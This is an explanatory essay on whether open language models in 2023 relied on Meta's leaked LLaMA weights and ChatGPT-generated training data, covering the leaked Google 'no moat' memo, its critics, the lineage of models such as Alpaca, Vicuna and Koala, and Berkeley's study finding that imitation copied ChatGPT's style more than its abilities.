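# Did open-source language models in 2023 depend on leaked LLaMA weights and ChatGPT outputs?

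## What did the Google memo claim, and what did its critics reply?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on one. At the start of 2023, the strongest models belonged to a handful of companies, which let customers use them over the internet but kept the models private. In late February, Meta offered researchers a family of models called LLaMA. The files leaked within about a week, and students, hobbyists and start-ups began building on them. By April, some of the resulting models seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT in their developers' own tests. People disagreed about whether open-source developers were overtaking the companies or relying on their work.

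Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, thought open-source models were overtaking Google's. He posted a document on an internal system in early April 2023, and colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to *We have no secret sauce* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). Someone then put it on a public Discord server. On 4 May the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad wrote in a note above the text that they had verified its authenticity, that it was one employee's opinion, and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in an interview a couple of months later that he thought the memo was real, that he had not read it in detail, and that he disagreed with its conclusions.

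The business term "moat" comes from the investor Warren Buffett and means a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's business. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) lists several kinds: lower costs through size, patents, a high price of entry, and a trusted brand. Sernau never defined the term. He wrote almost entirely about technology, and much of the later quarrel came from readers who were thinking of brands and customers.

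### From LLaMA to Alpaca

One model, Alpaca, illustrates nearly all the terms needed to follow the dispute. It was built on LLaMA, which Meta pretrained. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a vast body of text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may write more questions instead of an answer.

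In March 2023 a group at Stanford made Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, by fine-tuning LLaMA, which means training the existing model further on a much smaller dataset. The dataset held about 50,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the fine-tuning cost about $600. Fine-tuning one model on another's written output is called imitation. People loosely call such models open source, but "open-weight" is more exact for a model whose weights anyone can download, since its maker may still withhold the data and the code, and Meta's licence for LLaMA ruled out commercial use.

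A programmer, Eric Wang, then repeated the Stanford tuning within hours on a single consumer graphics card, using LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are stored in large matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of a matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the tuned model uses W + BA. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so the correction takes 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. People can share the correction as a small file without sharing LLaMA itself, but anyone who uses it still needs LLaMA. In *No Moat*, an episode of the podcast Latent Space that discussed the memo, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that each such correction fits one exact version of one base model.

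### Sernau's argument

Sernau's case starts from the leak of LLaMA, which he described as the first really capable base model available to outsiders. He argued that they could now do work that had once required a major research organisation. A LoRA update for a model of popular size cost about $100 and usually took less than a day. By his timeline, LLaMA was running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's miniature computer, on 12 March and at a practical speed on a MacBook on 18 March, after Georgi Gerganov had reduced each weight to four bits.

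Sernau next argued that small improvements add up. Different people can write corrections that teach a model to follow instructions, hold a dialogue or use tools, and all of these can be applied to the same base model. Each correction is low-rank, but the sum of many need not be, so over time they can change the model as thoroughly as full training would. A company that trains a new large model from scratch loses these accumulated improvements. Sernau concluded that small models which many people improve quickly will overtake large ones which a few people improve slowly. Customers would then have no reason to pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He advised Google to publish the weights of its own small models and seek the position Meta had reached by accident, with "an entire planet's worth of free labor" improving its design.

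Sernau's evidence that open models were catching up was weaker than his argument. He relied mainly on a chart of model scores. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) records that OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers, with ChatGPT's score set at 100%. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters (weights) scored 68%, Alpaca 76%, the newer Vicuna 92%, and Google's Bard 93%. Sernau himself called the method suspect. He also added labels to the chart to show the pace, putting Vicuna one week after Alpaca, but the Vicuna announcement he linked to is dated 30 March, seventeen days after Alpaca. He reported that in more than half of comparisons, human judges either preferred Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, to ChatGPT or had no preference. But ChatGPT kept a slight edge, so counting ties in its favour instead would give it a higher share than Koala's.

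Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. The $100 covers only the fine-tuning, not what Meta spent on pretraining LLaMA, the model that the outsiders fine-tuned.

In the text that Patel and Ahmad published, Sernau acknowledged that much of the innovation was built on Meta's leaked weights, and that Vicuna's makers had got round OpenAI's restrictions by collecting ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing site. He thought this dependence was temporary. The chip company Cerebras had trained a set of models from scratch on 28 March, which he took as evidence that the community no longer needed LLaMA. The volunteers of Open Assistant had published a dataset for tuning chatbots and had shown that it also worked on Pythia, a base model with no link to Meta. The memo therefore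 already included most of the facts that its critics raised, and they disagreed with Sernau mainly about how much those facts mattered.

### The rebuttal

The reply to Sernau consists of three claims, which critics usually made in one breath:

1. The weights were Meta's.
2. The tuning data came from ChatGPT and other OpenAI models.
3. Open-source developers had therefore invented little of their own, and could follow the leading companies but not lead them.

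Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, gave the clearest version of the critics' reply in May 2023, in Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*. He wrote that open models had recently improved mainly because a better base model had been released, with "a sprinkle of creativity" in the first round of fine-tuning. Sernau's memo had headed one passage "We need them more than they need us", meaning that Google needed open source. Lambert answered that the new models had collectively learned mostly from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and wrote, "Seems like they needed 'us' more than anything else." He added that OpenAI was also mostly setting the targets that everyone else aimed for.

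Lambert also argued that the companies had lasting advantages, the first of which was data from users. After pretraining and instruction tuning, companies put a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. By Lambert's rule of thumb, instruction tuning takes at least 10,000 written responses and RLHF at least 100,000 comparisons. The prompts have to resemble what real users ask, and developers can seldom scrape such prompts from the web. When he and his colleagues looked at public collections of ChatGPT prompts, only about half were useful on a generous reading. He guessed that Google and OpenAI might each receive 100,000 prompts a day, along with a record of how the users behaved. He rated Open Assistant's dataset the best open one for instruction tuning that his team had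 found, but doubted that open data would reach 75% of the quality of the companies' own.

The other advantage was habit, since the usual rule of thumb is that a new product has to be about ten times better before an average user switches, and "ChatGPT" was becoming the ordinary word for talking to an AI. Sernau's list of open-source feats therefore seemed irrelevant to Lambert, because running a language model on a phone doesn't stop Google from shipping its own model on the same phone. He agreed with Sernau about LoRA and about the value of small, well-chosen datasets.

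The best-known statement of the claim about invention is in an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo, which appeared in Slate and then, in June 2023, on Schneier on Security as *Open-Source LLMs*. They wrote that open source "isn't very good at original innovations", but that once its developers see an innovation and pick it up, they can be overwhelming. They meant this as praise, citing Linux and the Apache web server, which Sun and Netscape had failed to take seriously, and they expected open models to take power from the large companies. In business, a competitor that copies a leader's advances soon after they appear, but does not make them first, is called a fast follower. According to Latent Space, Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI itself released open models, argued that closed models will always outperform open ones because a closed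 company can add whatever open developers publish to what it already has.

But the claim about invention does not follow from the other two. Gerganov used Meta's weights, but his work to run them on laptops was new engineering. Conversely, Cerebras's engineers trained their own weights but took the architecture from OpenAI's GPT-3 and the training schedule from DeepMind's published research.

Some invention outside the companies also had nothing to do with LLaMA's leak. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group, replied to the memo that FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step in language models, had come out of its own academic circle and was used everywhere. The group added that academic laboratories had worked out "attention", the idea behind that step, before Google's researchers built the Transformer design around it. It was also proud of RedPajama, an open dataset, but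 that is a better example for the critics, because RedPajama's makers set out to reproduce the data on which Meta had trained LLaMA. The group thought that technical moats were eroding and had perhaps never been as deep as people supposed, but that business and resource moats were "not going anywhere", which is essentially Lambert's position.

Online forums began discussing the memo at once. It drew thousands of comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, according to *We Have No Moat* (Zemlin, 2025). In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Leong (2023) reposted the text on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in the dangers of AI, and called it "incredibly scary" because it suggested that dangerous abilities would spread widely. Much of the discussion under the post was about whether the new models were as good as Sernau claimed. One commenter expected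 the claims of parity to be hugely exaggerated, as such claims in machine learning often are, and thought that the abilities most relevant to catastrophic risk would depend on the quality of the base model. Another had found Vicuna not obviously worse than ChatGPT in short conversations, but had not tested its reasoning. A third reported that the models he ran at home could not keep a Python program coherent, and that one had tried to close blocks with curly braces, which Python does not use for that purpose. Some agreed with Sernau, and one predicted that open source would far surpass OpenAI and Google within two years.

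Willison admired the memo but shared part of the doubt. He said on Latent Space that none of the open models was quite as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, though they were "within spitting distance in some respects".

### Dependence as evidence for the memo

Sernau claimed both that open source was "lapping" Google, meaning it was already ahead in the ways that counted, and that Google and OpenAI had no moat. These claims need different evidence. If open models got their abilities from Meta and OpenAI, that is a serious objection to the first claim. It may well support the second, because an advantage that others can copy for a few hundred dollars gives a company little protection from competitors.

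Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had made this argument on Twitter on 14 March 2023, the day after Alpaca came out and some three weeks before Sernau's memo. Yudkowsky (2023) described a chatbot as two investments. The first, the base model, takes a great deal of computing, but the process is simple and the text is mostly public. The second, fine-tuning, takes little computing but needs private data that is expensive to produce, and companies had been counting on that data as part of their moat. Alpaca suggested to him that competitors can copy the second investment by using the product, because anyone who already has a comparable base model can collect a chatbot's answers and train the base model to give similar ones. He concluded that a company could profit only if its moat was something other than the model's abilities, if it hid the model's inputs and outputs from customers,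 or if it could successfully sue the imitators. No court had yet ruled on such a lawsuit, and he expected that a ban on selling imitations would send them to file-sharing networks.

Some readers answered that this was only "knowledge distillation", a method researchers had long known. Yudkowsky objected that distillation in the strict sense needs more than text. It trains a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. If the teacher gives a word v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training minimises the sum of −p(v) log q(v) over the whole vocabulary. Training on the teacher's text alone uses only the single word w that the teacher produced, and minimises −log q(w). The text carries far less information per word than the probabilities, and it is all that an ordinary customer receives. Yudkowsky thought Alpaca was news because the text alone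 seemed to be enough.

If he was right, Lambert's data moat is at risk, since the companies would be giving away the benefit of their private prompts and comparisons with every answer. Rickard drew that conclusion in *The New AI Moats*, his reply to the memo, arguing that data is no longer a moat because one model can generate training data for another. But the argument depends on how good the copy is. Imitators gain less if their models learn ChatGPT's manner but not its knowledge, a possibility that researchers at Berkeley soon tested.

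Sernau also thought that licences hardly bind individuals, who can immediately experiment with whatever has leaked. Lambert replied that companies drive almost the whole economy, so models and datasets with doubtful licences are irrelevant to the question of moats. A business that cannot legally sell a product built on LLaMA takes few customers from OpenAI, even if the tuning was cheap.

Yudkowsky's argument also covers only the tuning. He corrected readers who thought Stanford had made a whole chatbot for $600, explaining that the group had altered an existing model. Nobody had shown a cheap way to copy a base model, and outsiders had a strong one in March 2023 only because Meta had paid for it and then lost control of the files. This is weak evidence that Google and OpenAI lacked a moat in pretraining. It does show that such a moat is hard for any one company to defend alone, because a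 single well-funded rival can make a comparable base model available to everyone, through carelessness or by choice.

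## How many of the models the memo praised were built on LLaMA and ChatGPT outputs?

Sernau's memo ends with a timeline of events since Meta announced LLaMA. Apart from a demonstration on a Raspberry Pi, it lists nine models and tools from outside Google, OpenAI and Meta. Eight of the nine used LLaMA's weights in at least one version, and six used text generated by OpenAI's models. Three of those six, Vicuna, GPT4All and Koala, used ChatGPT's answers. Alpaca used answers from text-davinci-003, a different OpenAI model, and alpaca-lora and LLaMA-Adapter reused Alpaca's examples.

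The table adds Dolly 2.0, which the software company Databricks released on 12 April 2023. Sernau left it out, although it would have helped his case because Databricks used neither LLaMA nor OpenAI's text to build it.

| Release (2023) | Starting weights | Tuning data | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 13 March | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 examples by text-davinci-003 | A cheap recipe that others could repeat |
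| alpaca-lora, March | LLaMA 7B | Alpaca's examples | The same tuning on one consumer graphics card |
| llama.cpp, 18 March | LLaMA | None | Software that runs the model on a laptop, with 4-bit weights |
| Vicuna, 30 March | LLaMA 13B | About 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations | Training on long conversations; GPT-4 as judge |
| GPT4All, March | LLaMA 7B | 437,605 prompts with ChatGPT's answers | A much larger dataset; a version for ordinary computers |
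| Cerebras-GPT, 28 March | None: trained from scratch | None: base models only | An open, repeatable recipe for efficient pretraining |
| LLaMA-Adapter, 28 March | LLaMA 7B | Alpaca's examples; a separate set for questions with pictures | A new tuning method |
| Koala, 3 April | LLaMA 13B | Includes shared ChatGPT conversations | A comparison with ChatGPT by human judges |
| Open Assistant, 15 April | Pythia 12B or LLaMA 30B | Conversations written by volunteers | A large public dataset of human answers and rankings |
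| Dolly 2.0, 12 April (not in the memo) | Pythia 12B | About 15,000 examples by Databricks employees | Tuning data that businesses may use |

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues were open in *Alpaca* about building on LLaMA and the outputs of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They named two obstacles to training a good instruction-following model on an academic budget: finding a strong pretrained model and finding good instruction data. Meta's release of LLaMA removed the first. For the data, they used self-instruct, a method other academics had published in 2022, in which an existing strong model writes the instructions and answers. They prompted text-davinci-003 with examples from a set of 175 human-written instructions and answers until they had 52,000, which cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors,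 and cost less than $100.

The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The authors were judging their own model on a small set of single questions, and they acknowledged that the test was limited. They prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers to develop competing models from its output. In their acknowledgements they wrote that Alpaca "depends directly and critically on existing works" and thanked Meta and OpenAI.

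LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), describes how a team from Berkeley and four other universities fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations collected from the sharing site ShareGPT. The team adapted Alpaca's training code to handle conversations of several turns and raised the maximum text length from 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). They published the weights and the code but had no plans to publish the conversations.

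LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on the same test that produced the model scores in Sernau's chart. GPT-4 wrote 80 questions in eight categories, then read pairs of answers and marked each out of ten. Vicuna's marks totalled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code or mathematics.

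The marks give further reasons for doubt. GPT-4 gave Vicuna 638 points when comparing its answers with ChatGPT's, but 704 when comparing them with Alpaca's. That 66-point difference is larger than the 55 points between Vicuna and ChatGPT. The scale also starts high, since untuned LLaMA, which barely follows instructions, got 68% on Sernau's chart. The order of the answers also affects the marks. When Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *QLoRA*, Vicuna scored 91.2% of ChatGPT's marks with the answers in one order and 98.7% in the other.

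### What the $300 left out

LMSYS put the cost of fine-tuning Vicuna-13B at about $300. The run used eight A100 GPUs for 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours. *LLaMA*, Meta's paper on its models (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), gives 135,168 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU for pretraining LLaMA-13B, so Meta had already used 704 times as much computing as the Vicuna run.

LMSYS paid only $300 to train Vicuna because it rented spare capacity, which cloud companies sell at a discount and can take back at any time. At the same price per hour, the pretraining would have cost 704 × $300, or about $211,000. LMSYS estimated that its run would have cost about $1,000 without the discount, and at that rate the pretraining comes to about $704,000. Even this covers only the final run for one model. Touvron and colleagues estimated that the final runs for all four sizes of LLaMA together used 777 megawatt-hours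 of electricity, while the whole project, on 2,048 processors over about five months, used 2,638. Most of the computing therefore went into other work, presumably experiments and abandoned attempts.

The $300 also excludes the cost of producing the tuning data. ShareGPT's users wrote the prompts, and OpenAI paid to develop and run the model that answered them.

Sernau put the training cost of GPT4All, a model from the start-up Nomic AI, at $100. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023), in *GPT4All*, reported the same figure for the final run, but they had spent about $800 on processors and $500 on OpenAI's service to develop the model. That is still very cheap, which supports Sernau's view that almost anyone could now tune a model.

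### The other models built on LLaMA

Nomic's GPT4All shows how hard LLaMA's weights were to replace in the spring of 2023. In one week in March, Nomic collected roughly a million answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. It removed refusals, garbled text and very short answers, then tuned LLaMA-7B on the remaining 437,605 examples. Businesses wanted a version they could use, but LLaMA's licence ruled that out, so Nomic repeated the procedure on GPT-J, an openly licensed model from 2021. The result did no better than other prominent open models. For its next version, Nomic went back to LLaMA, using the 13B model, because LLaMA was the stronger base.

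Sernau wrote that Berkeley's researchers had trained Koala "entirely using freely available data". At most, this means that they could collect the data without paying. *Koala*, the model card from Berkeley AI Research, limits the weights to academic research and makes their use subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for text generated by its models, and ShareGPT's privacy practices. Like Vicuna, Koala therefore relied on both Meta and OpenAI.

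Sernau also thought that people could share low-rank corrections without being bound by Meta's licence, because the corrections are separate from the original weights. The card conflicts with this claim too, since BAIR published only the difference between Koala's weights and LLaMA's but still treated Meta's licence as binding.

### Who needed the leak?

Meta had offered LLaMA's weights to researchers before they leaked, though critics spoke of "leaked weights". Taori and colleagues mention Meta's release but not a leak, and they asked Meta for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights. University researchers also helped make Vicuna, Koala and LLaMA-Adapter, so they were the kind of applicants Meta had in mind. These four models probably depended on Meta sharing LLaMA with researchers, but not on the leak.

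Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Cerebras-GPT* that they believed LLaMA-13B was better than their own largest model but had been unable to get access to test it. Cerebras, a chip company, evidently could not get the weights from Meta and seems to have been unwilling to use a leaked copy, though copies had been circulating for weeks. Anand and colleagues count Nomic's GPT4All among the grassroots projects that tuned LLaMA after its weights leaked on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. They date the leak to less than a week before GPT-4's release on 14 March, somewhat later than Sernau's date of 3 March.

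The leak probably mattered most for alpaca-lora and llama.cpp, programs by Eric Wang and Georgi Gerganov that let people tune or run LLaMA at home. Most of those people had no research post, so they had little hope of getting Meta's approval. Without the leak, university groups would probably still have made the best-known models on Sernau's list, but far fewer people could have experimented with them. This matters to his argument because he expected open source to win through the number of people making improvements.

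### Models that used neither

Outsiders had base models before LLaMA, including GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, all associated with the volunteer research group EleutherAI. These models were weaker than LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns about 25%.

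Sernau used Cerebras-GPT as evidence of independence from LLaMA. Its engineers trained seven models on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, using about 20 tokens for each parameter. DeepMind's researchers had found that this ratio gave the best model for a fixed amount of computing. It saves money in training but does not produce the strongest model of a given size. Dey and colleagues thought LLaMA-13B was better because Meta had trained it on four times as many tokens.

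Sernau also wrote that Cerebras-GPT beat earlier imitations of GPT-3 "by a wide margin". Across seven tests of common-sense reasoning, the 13B model averaged 57.0%, against 56.2% for Pythia-12B and 55.6% for Meta's 13B OPT model. The 6.7B version averaged 51.2%, below GPT-J's 55.6%. So Cerebras's engineers had shown that outsiders could pretrain a model without LLaMA, but not that they could match LLaMA.

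Open Assistant's data is a better example of independence. The non-profit LAION began the project in 2022, before LLaMA existed, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the assistant. The organisers forbade text copied from chatbots, banned people who posted it, and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". They admitted that some ChatGPT text had probably got through.

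Sernau's heading for this release was "Open Source RLHF at ChatGPT Levels", but the developers reported that RLHF improved their models less, and less consistently, than it had improved OpenAI's. The choice of base model seems to have mattered a great deal. ChatGPT scored 0.87 on OpenAI Evals, a collection of tests that OpenAI published, while the version built on LLaMA-30B scored about 0.5 and the version built on Pythia-12B scored 0.10. Some of the gap between the two versions must come from size, since the LLaMA model had more than twice as many parameters.

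Databricks went from using OpenAI's text to avoiding it within three weeks. For the first Dolly, in March, its engineers tuned GPT-J on Alpaca's examples, and Willison (2023) regretted that they had reused data with a restrictive licence. For Dolly 2.0, Databricks tuned Pythia-12B on about 15,000 examples written by its own employees. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* says that the model "is not a state-of-the-art generative language model". Dolly 2.0 got a combined score of 0.568 on seven tests, while the first Dolly got 0.583 with half as many parameters. The switch to employee-written examples may explain the lower score, but the first Dolly was also tuned on over three times as many examples, and Databricks said that the cause needed further study.

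On 3 May 2023, the day before the memo became public, LMSYS published a ranking that included both Dolly 2.0 and Open Assistant. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), visitors typed any question, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. LMSYS used about 4,700 votes to calculate Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected chance that the first wins is 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

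| Rank | Model | Rating | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vicuna-13B | 1169 | LLaMA |
| 2 | Koala-13B | 1082 | LLaMA |
| 3 | Open Assistant 12B | 1065 | Pythia |
| 4 | Alpaca-13B | 1008 | LLaMA |
| 5 | ChatGLM-6B | 985 | Tsinghua University's own |
| 6 | FastChat-T5-3B | 951 | Google's FLAN-T5 |
| 7 | Dolly 2.0 12B | 944 | Pythia |
| 8 | LLaMA-13B, untuned | 932 | LLaMA |
| 9 | StableLM 7B | 858 | Stability AI's own |

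Three of the top four were built on both LLaMA's weights and text from OpenAI's models. Open Assistant, which used neither, came third, almost level with Koala. By the formula, it would lose to Vicuna about 65% of the time and beat Alpaca about 58% of the time. Dolly 2.0 finished well below these four but slightly above untuned LLaMA, so visitors could like a weaker base model with some tuning as much as a stronger one with none.

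The ranking is rough because nine models make 36 possible pairs, which left only about 130 votes per pair on average, and LMSYS had at first favoured some pairings over others. It also did not include ChatGPT or GPT-4, so it can show which open models people preferred, but not whether any had caught up with OpenAI.

### What was new, and who made it

LoRA, the technique Sernau most wanted Google to adopt, came from Microsoft, where Edward Hu and colleagues published it in 2021, and Wang applied it to LLaMA. Most of the tuned models on Sernau's list also combined existing methods. But some of the work was new, and much of that came from people outside the leading companies who were using Meta's weights.

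Gerganov's llama.cpp ran LLaMA but needed no text from ChatGPT, because he wasn't training a model. LLaMA-13B normally stores each weight in 16 bits, which takes 26 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops had. At 4 bits, the weights take about 6.5 gigabytes. Researchers had already compressed models this way, which is called quantization, but according to the memo that Patel and Ahmad published, Gerganov's version was the first to run fast enough to be practical without a graphics processor.

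*LLaMA-Adapter* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new tuning method from researchers in Shanghai, Hong Kong and Los Angeles. The method keeps LLaMA's weights fixed and adds 1.2 million trainable numbers to its upper layers. It multiplies the effect of these additions by tanh(g), where g is a learned number that starts at zero. The model therefore behaves exactly like LLaMA when training begins, and the additions take effect only as g moves away from zero. Tuning on Alpaca's examples took under an hour on eight A100s.

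Sernau listed the method's record score on ScienceQA, a test of science questions with pictures, among problems that open source had solved. For that test, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on ScienceQA's own training questions instead of Alpaca's examples, so the result did not depend on text from ChatGPT. But the score measured skill at one kind of exam, which is much narrower than a general ability to understand images.

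QLoRA appeared later in May 2023, too late for the memo, and was probably the most useful invention of the group. Fine-tuning LLaMA's 65B model normally took more than 780 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington reduced that to under 48, which fits on one professional card. They froze the base model, stored its weights in 4 bits each, and trained a 16-bit LoRA correction on top. The software converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits for each calculation.

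Four bits allow only 16 values, so it matters where they lie. A trained model's weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, and the team spaced the values so that each would stand for about the same number of weights. Every block of 64 weights also needs a scaling constant, which at 32 bits adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. Compressing the constants too reduces this overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 gigabytes on the 65B model. In their tests, the method matched ordinary 16-bit tuning.

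QLoRA soon became standard among people working with LLaMA, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). It has also outlasted the models it was designed for. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, describes using it on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

Dettmers and colleagues also used QLoRA to make a chatbot, Guanaco, by tuning LLaMA on about 9,000 of Open Assistant's human-written conversations. In the Vicuna test, the 65B version scored 99.3% as high as ChatGPT, while the same base model tuned on Alpaca's examples scored 70.7%. At 13B, Guanaco scored 90.4% and Vicuna 94.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Human authorship was not enough by itself, since a 13B model tuned on a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic scored only 62.5%. But a small set of good conversations written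 by volunteers worked about as well as 70,000 from ChatGPT, so by May 2023 open developers could do without OpenAI's text more easily than without Meta's weights.

The 99.3% figure isn't proof that Guanaco equalled ChatGPT, and Dettmers and colleagues warned that the chatbot tests of the time were not trustworthy. The comparison between datasets is more reliable, because GPT-4 graded answers to the same questions from models built on the same base model. Alpaca may still have scored lower partly because its answers were shorter, since Taori and colleagues had noticed that it usually wrote shorter answers than ChatGPT.

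## Did training on ChatGPT's answers pass on its abilities, or only its style?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that training a model on ChatGPT's answers passed on ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge or skill, except on a narrow task that the training data covered heavily. Eight Berkeley researchers tested this in May 2023, the month the memo became public, and cited the memo as a sign of a growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. Seven of them had also made Koala, one of the models Sernau praised, so they were testing a method they had used themselves. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

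### The Berkeley experiment

The team fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on amounts of ChatGPT text ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public collection for comparing the chatbot with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They also made a narrow dataset for Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia. They took ten questions and answers from the test's validation set and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones, showing it five examples at a time.

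About 70 crowd workers then judged answers to 255 new prompts. For each prompt, a worker compared an answer from ChatGPT with one from an imitation model, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Like Koala's earlier figure, this percentage counts ties in the imitation model's favour.

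The same models did far worse on tests with fixed right answers. On MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval (a test of writing short computer programs), the models tuned on the broad dataset did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT text did not help.

| Natural Questions score | No tuning | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
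| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the narrow dataset closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT, even though that dataset was much smaller than the broad one.

Some of these changes probably reflect the form of the answers more than the facts in them. Natural Questions gives credit only when an answer exactly matches an accepted one, which penalises a model trained to answer conversationally. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that this mismatch caused the declines. By the same reasoning, the narrow dataset may have helped partly because its answers were only a few words long. Its 6,000 examples can't have contained most of the facts in the test, so LLaMA had presumably learned some of the answers in pretraining, and the dataset trained it to give them in the right form.

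### Why raters overestimated the copies

The researchers also measured how closely the tuned models' answers resembled ChatGPT's. They used the similarity between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt as a rough upper limit.

| Resemblance to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA, untuned | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
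| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Tone was the quickest to copy, reaching 99% after only 20 million tokens. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT and the best imitation model were asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Both opened with an overview, listed differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout, but a reader would need to know the algorithms to notice.

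Few crowd workers had that knowledge or the time to look things up. The team had also left out programming prompts because the workers could not reliably review them, which removed a subject where the imitators were weak. GPT-4's judgments followed the same pattern as the workers', though they favoured ChatGPT slightly more. This is another reason to distrust the chart in Sernau's memo, which also relied on GPT-4's judgments.

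Copying ChatGPT's style was useful in itself. The tuned models stayed on task, and they produced less toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT's answers to decline some requests. A developer with a good base model could get this behavior without paying people to write examples.

### Why a better base model helped more

Using a larger base model raised both the workers' ratings and the benchmark scores, while adding imitation data raised neither for long. Gudibande and colleagues thought this was because fine-tuning on so little text mostly teaches a model to draw on what it already knows. Meta had pretrained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as much text as the largest imitation dataset.

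Imitating a stronger model may even teach a weaker one to state facts it hasn't learned. Suppose ChatGPT correctly answers a question about an obscure battle that LLaMA never learned about. Training on that answer pushes LLaMA to produce the same names and dates anyway. LLaMA may memorise that answer, but it can also learn to state names and dates confidently in response to other questions, whether or not it has learned them.

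These results support the critics' claim about weights. The base model mattered most, as Lambert had said, and Vicuna and related models were further from ChatGPT than their developers' tests implied. Sernau's statement that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" was nearly true for crowd workers reading short answers, but it was not true of the models' abilities.

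But the results weaken the claim that open models depended on ChatGPT's answers. If those answers supplied mainly tone and layout, open developers depended less on OpenAI and more on Meta than Lambert had suggested. Guanaco's later result fits this view, since it did about as well as Vicuna after tuning on volunteers' conversations. It is also hard to argue both that open models were much worse than ChatGPT and that they had taken its abilities.

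The experiment also bears on which companies could keep their lead over imitators. Gudibande and colleagues thought that a company with a much stronger base model could, while one that tuned a publicly available model on private data was easier to copy. Yudkowsky had assumed in his argument that the imitator had a comparable base model, but in May 2023 hobbyists and university groups had none as strong as OpenAI's.

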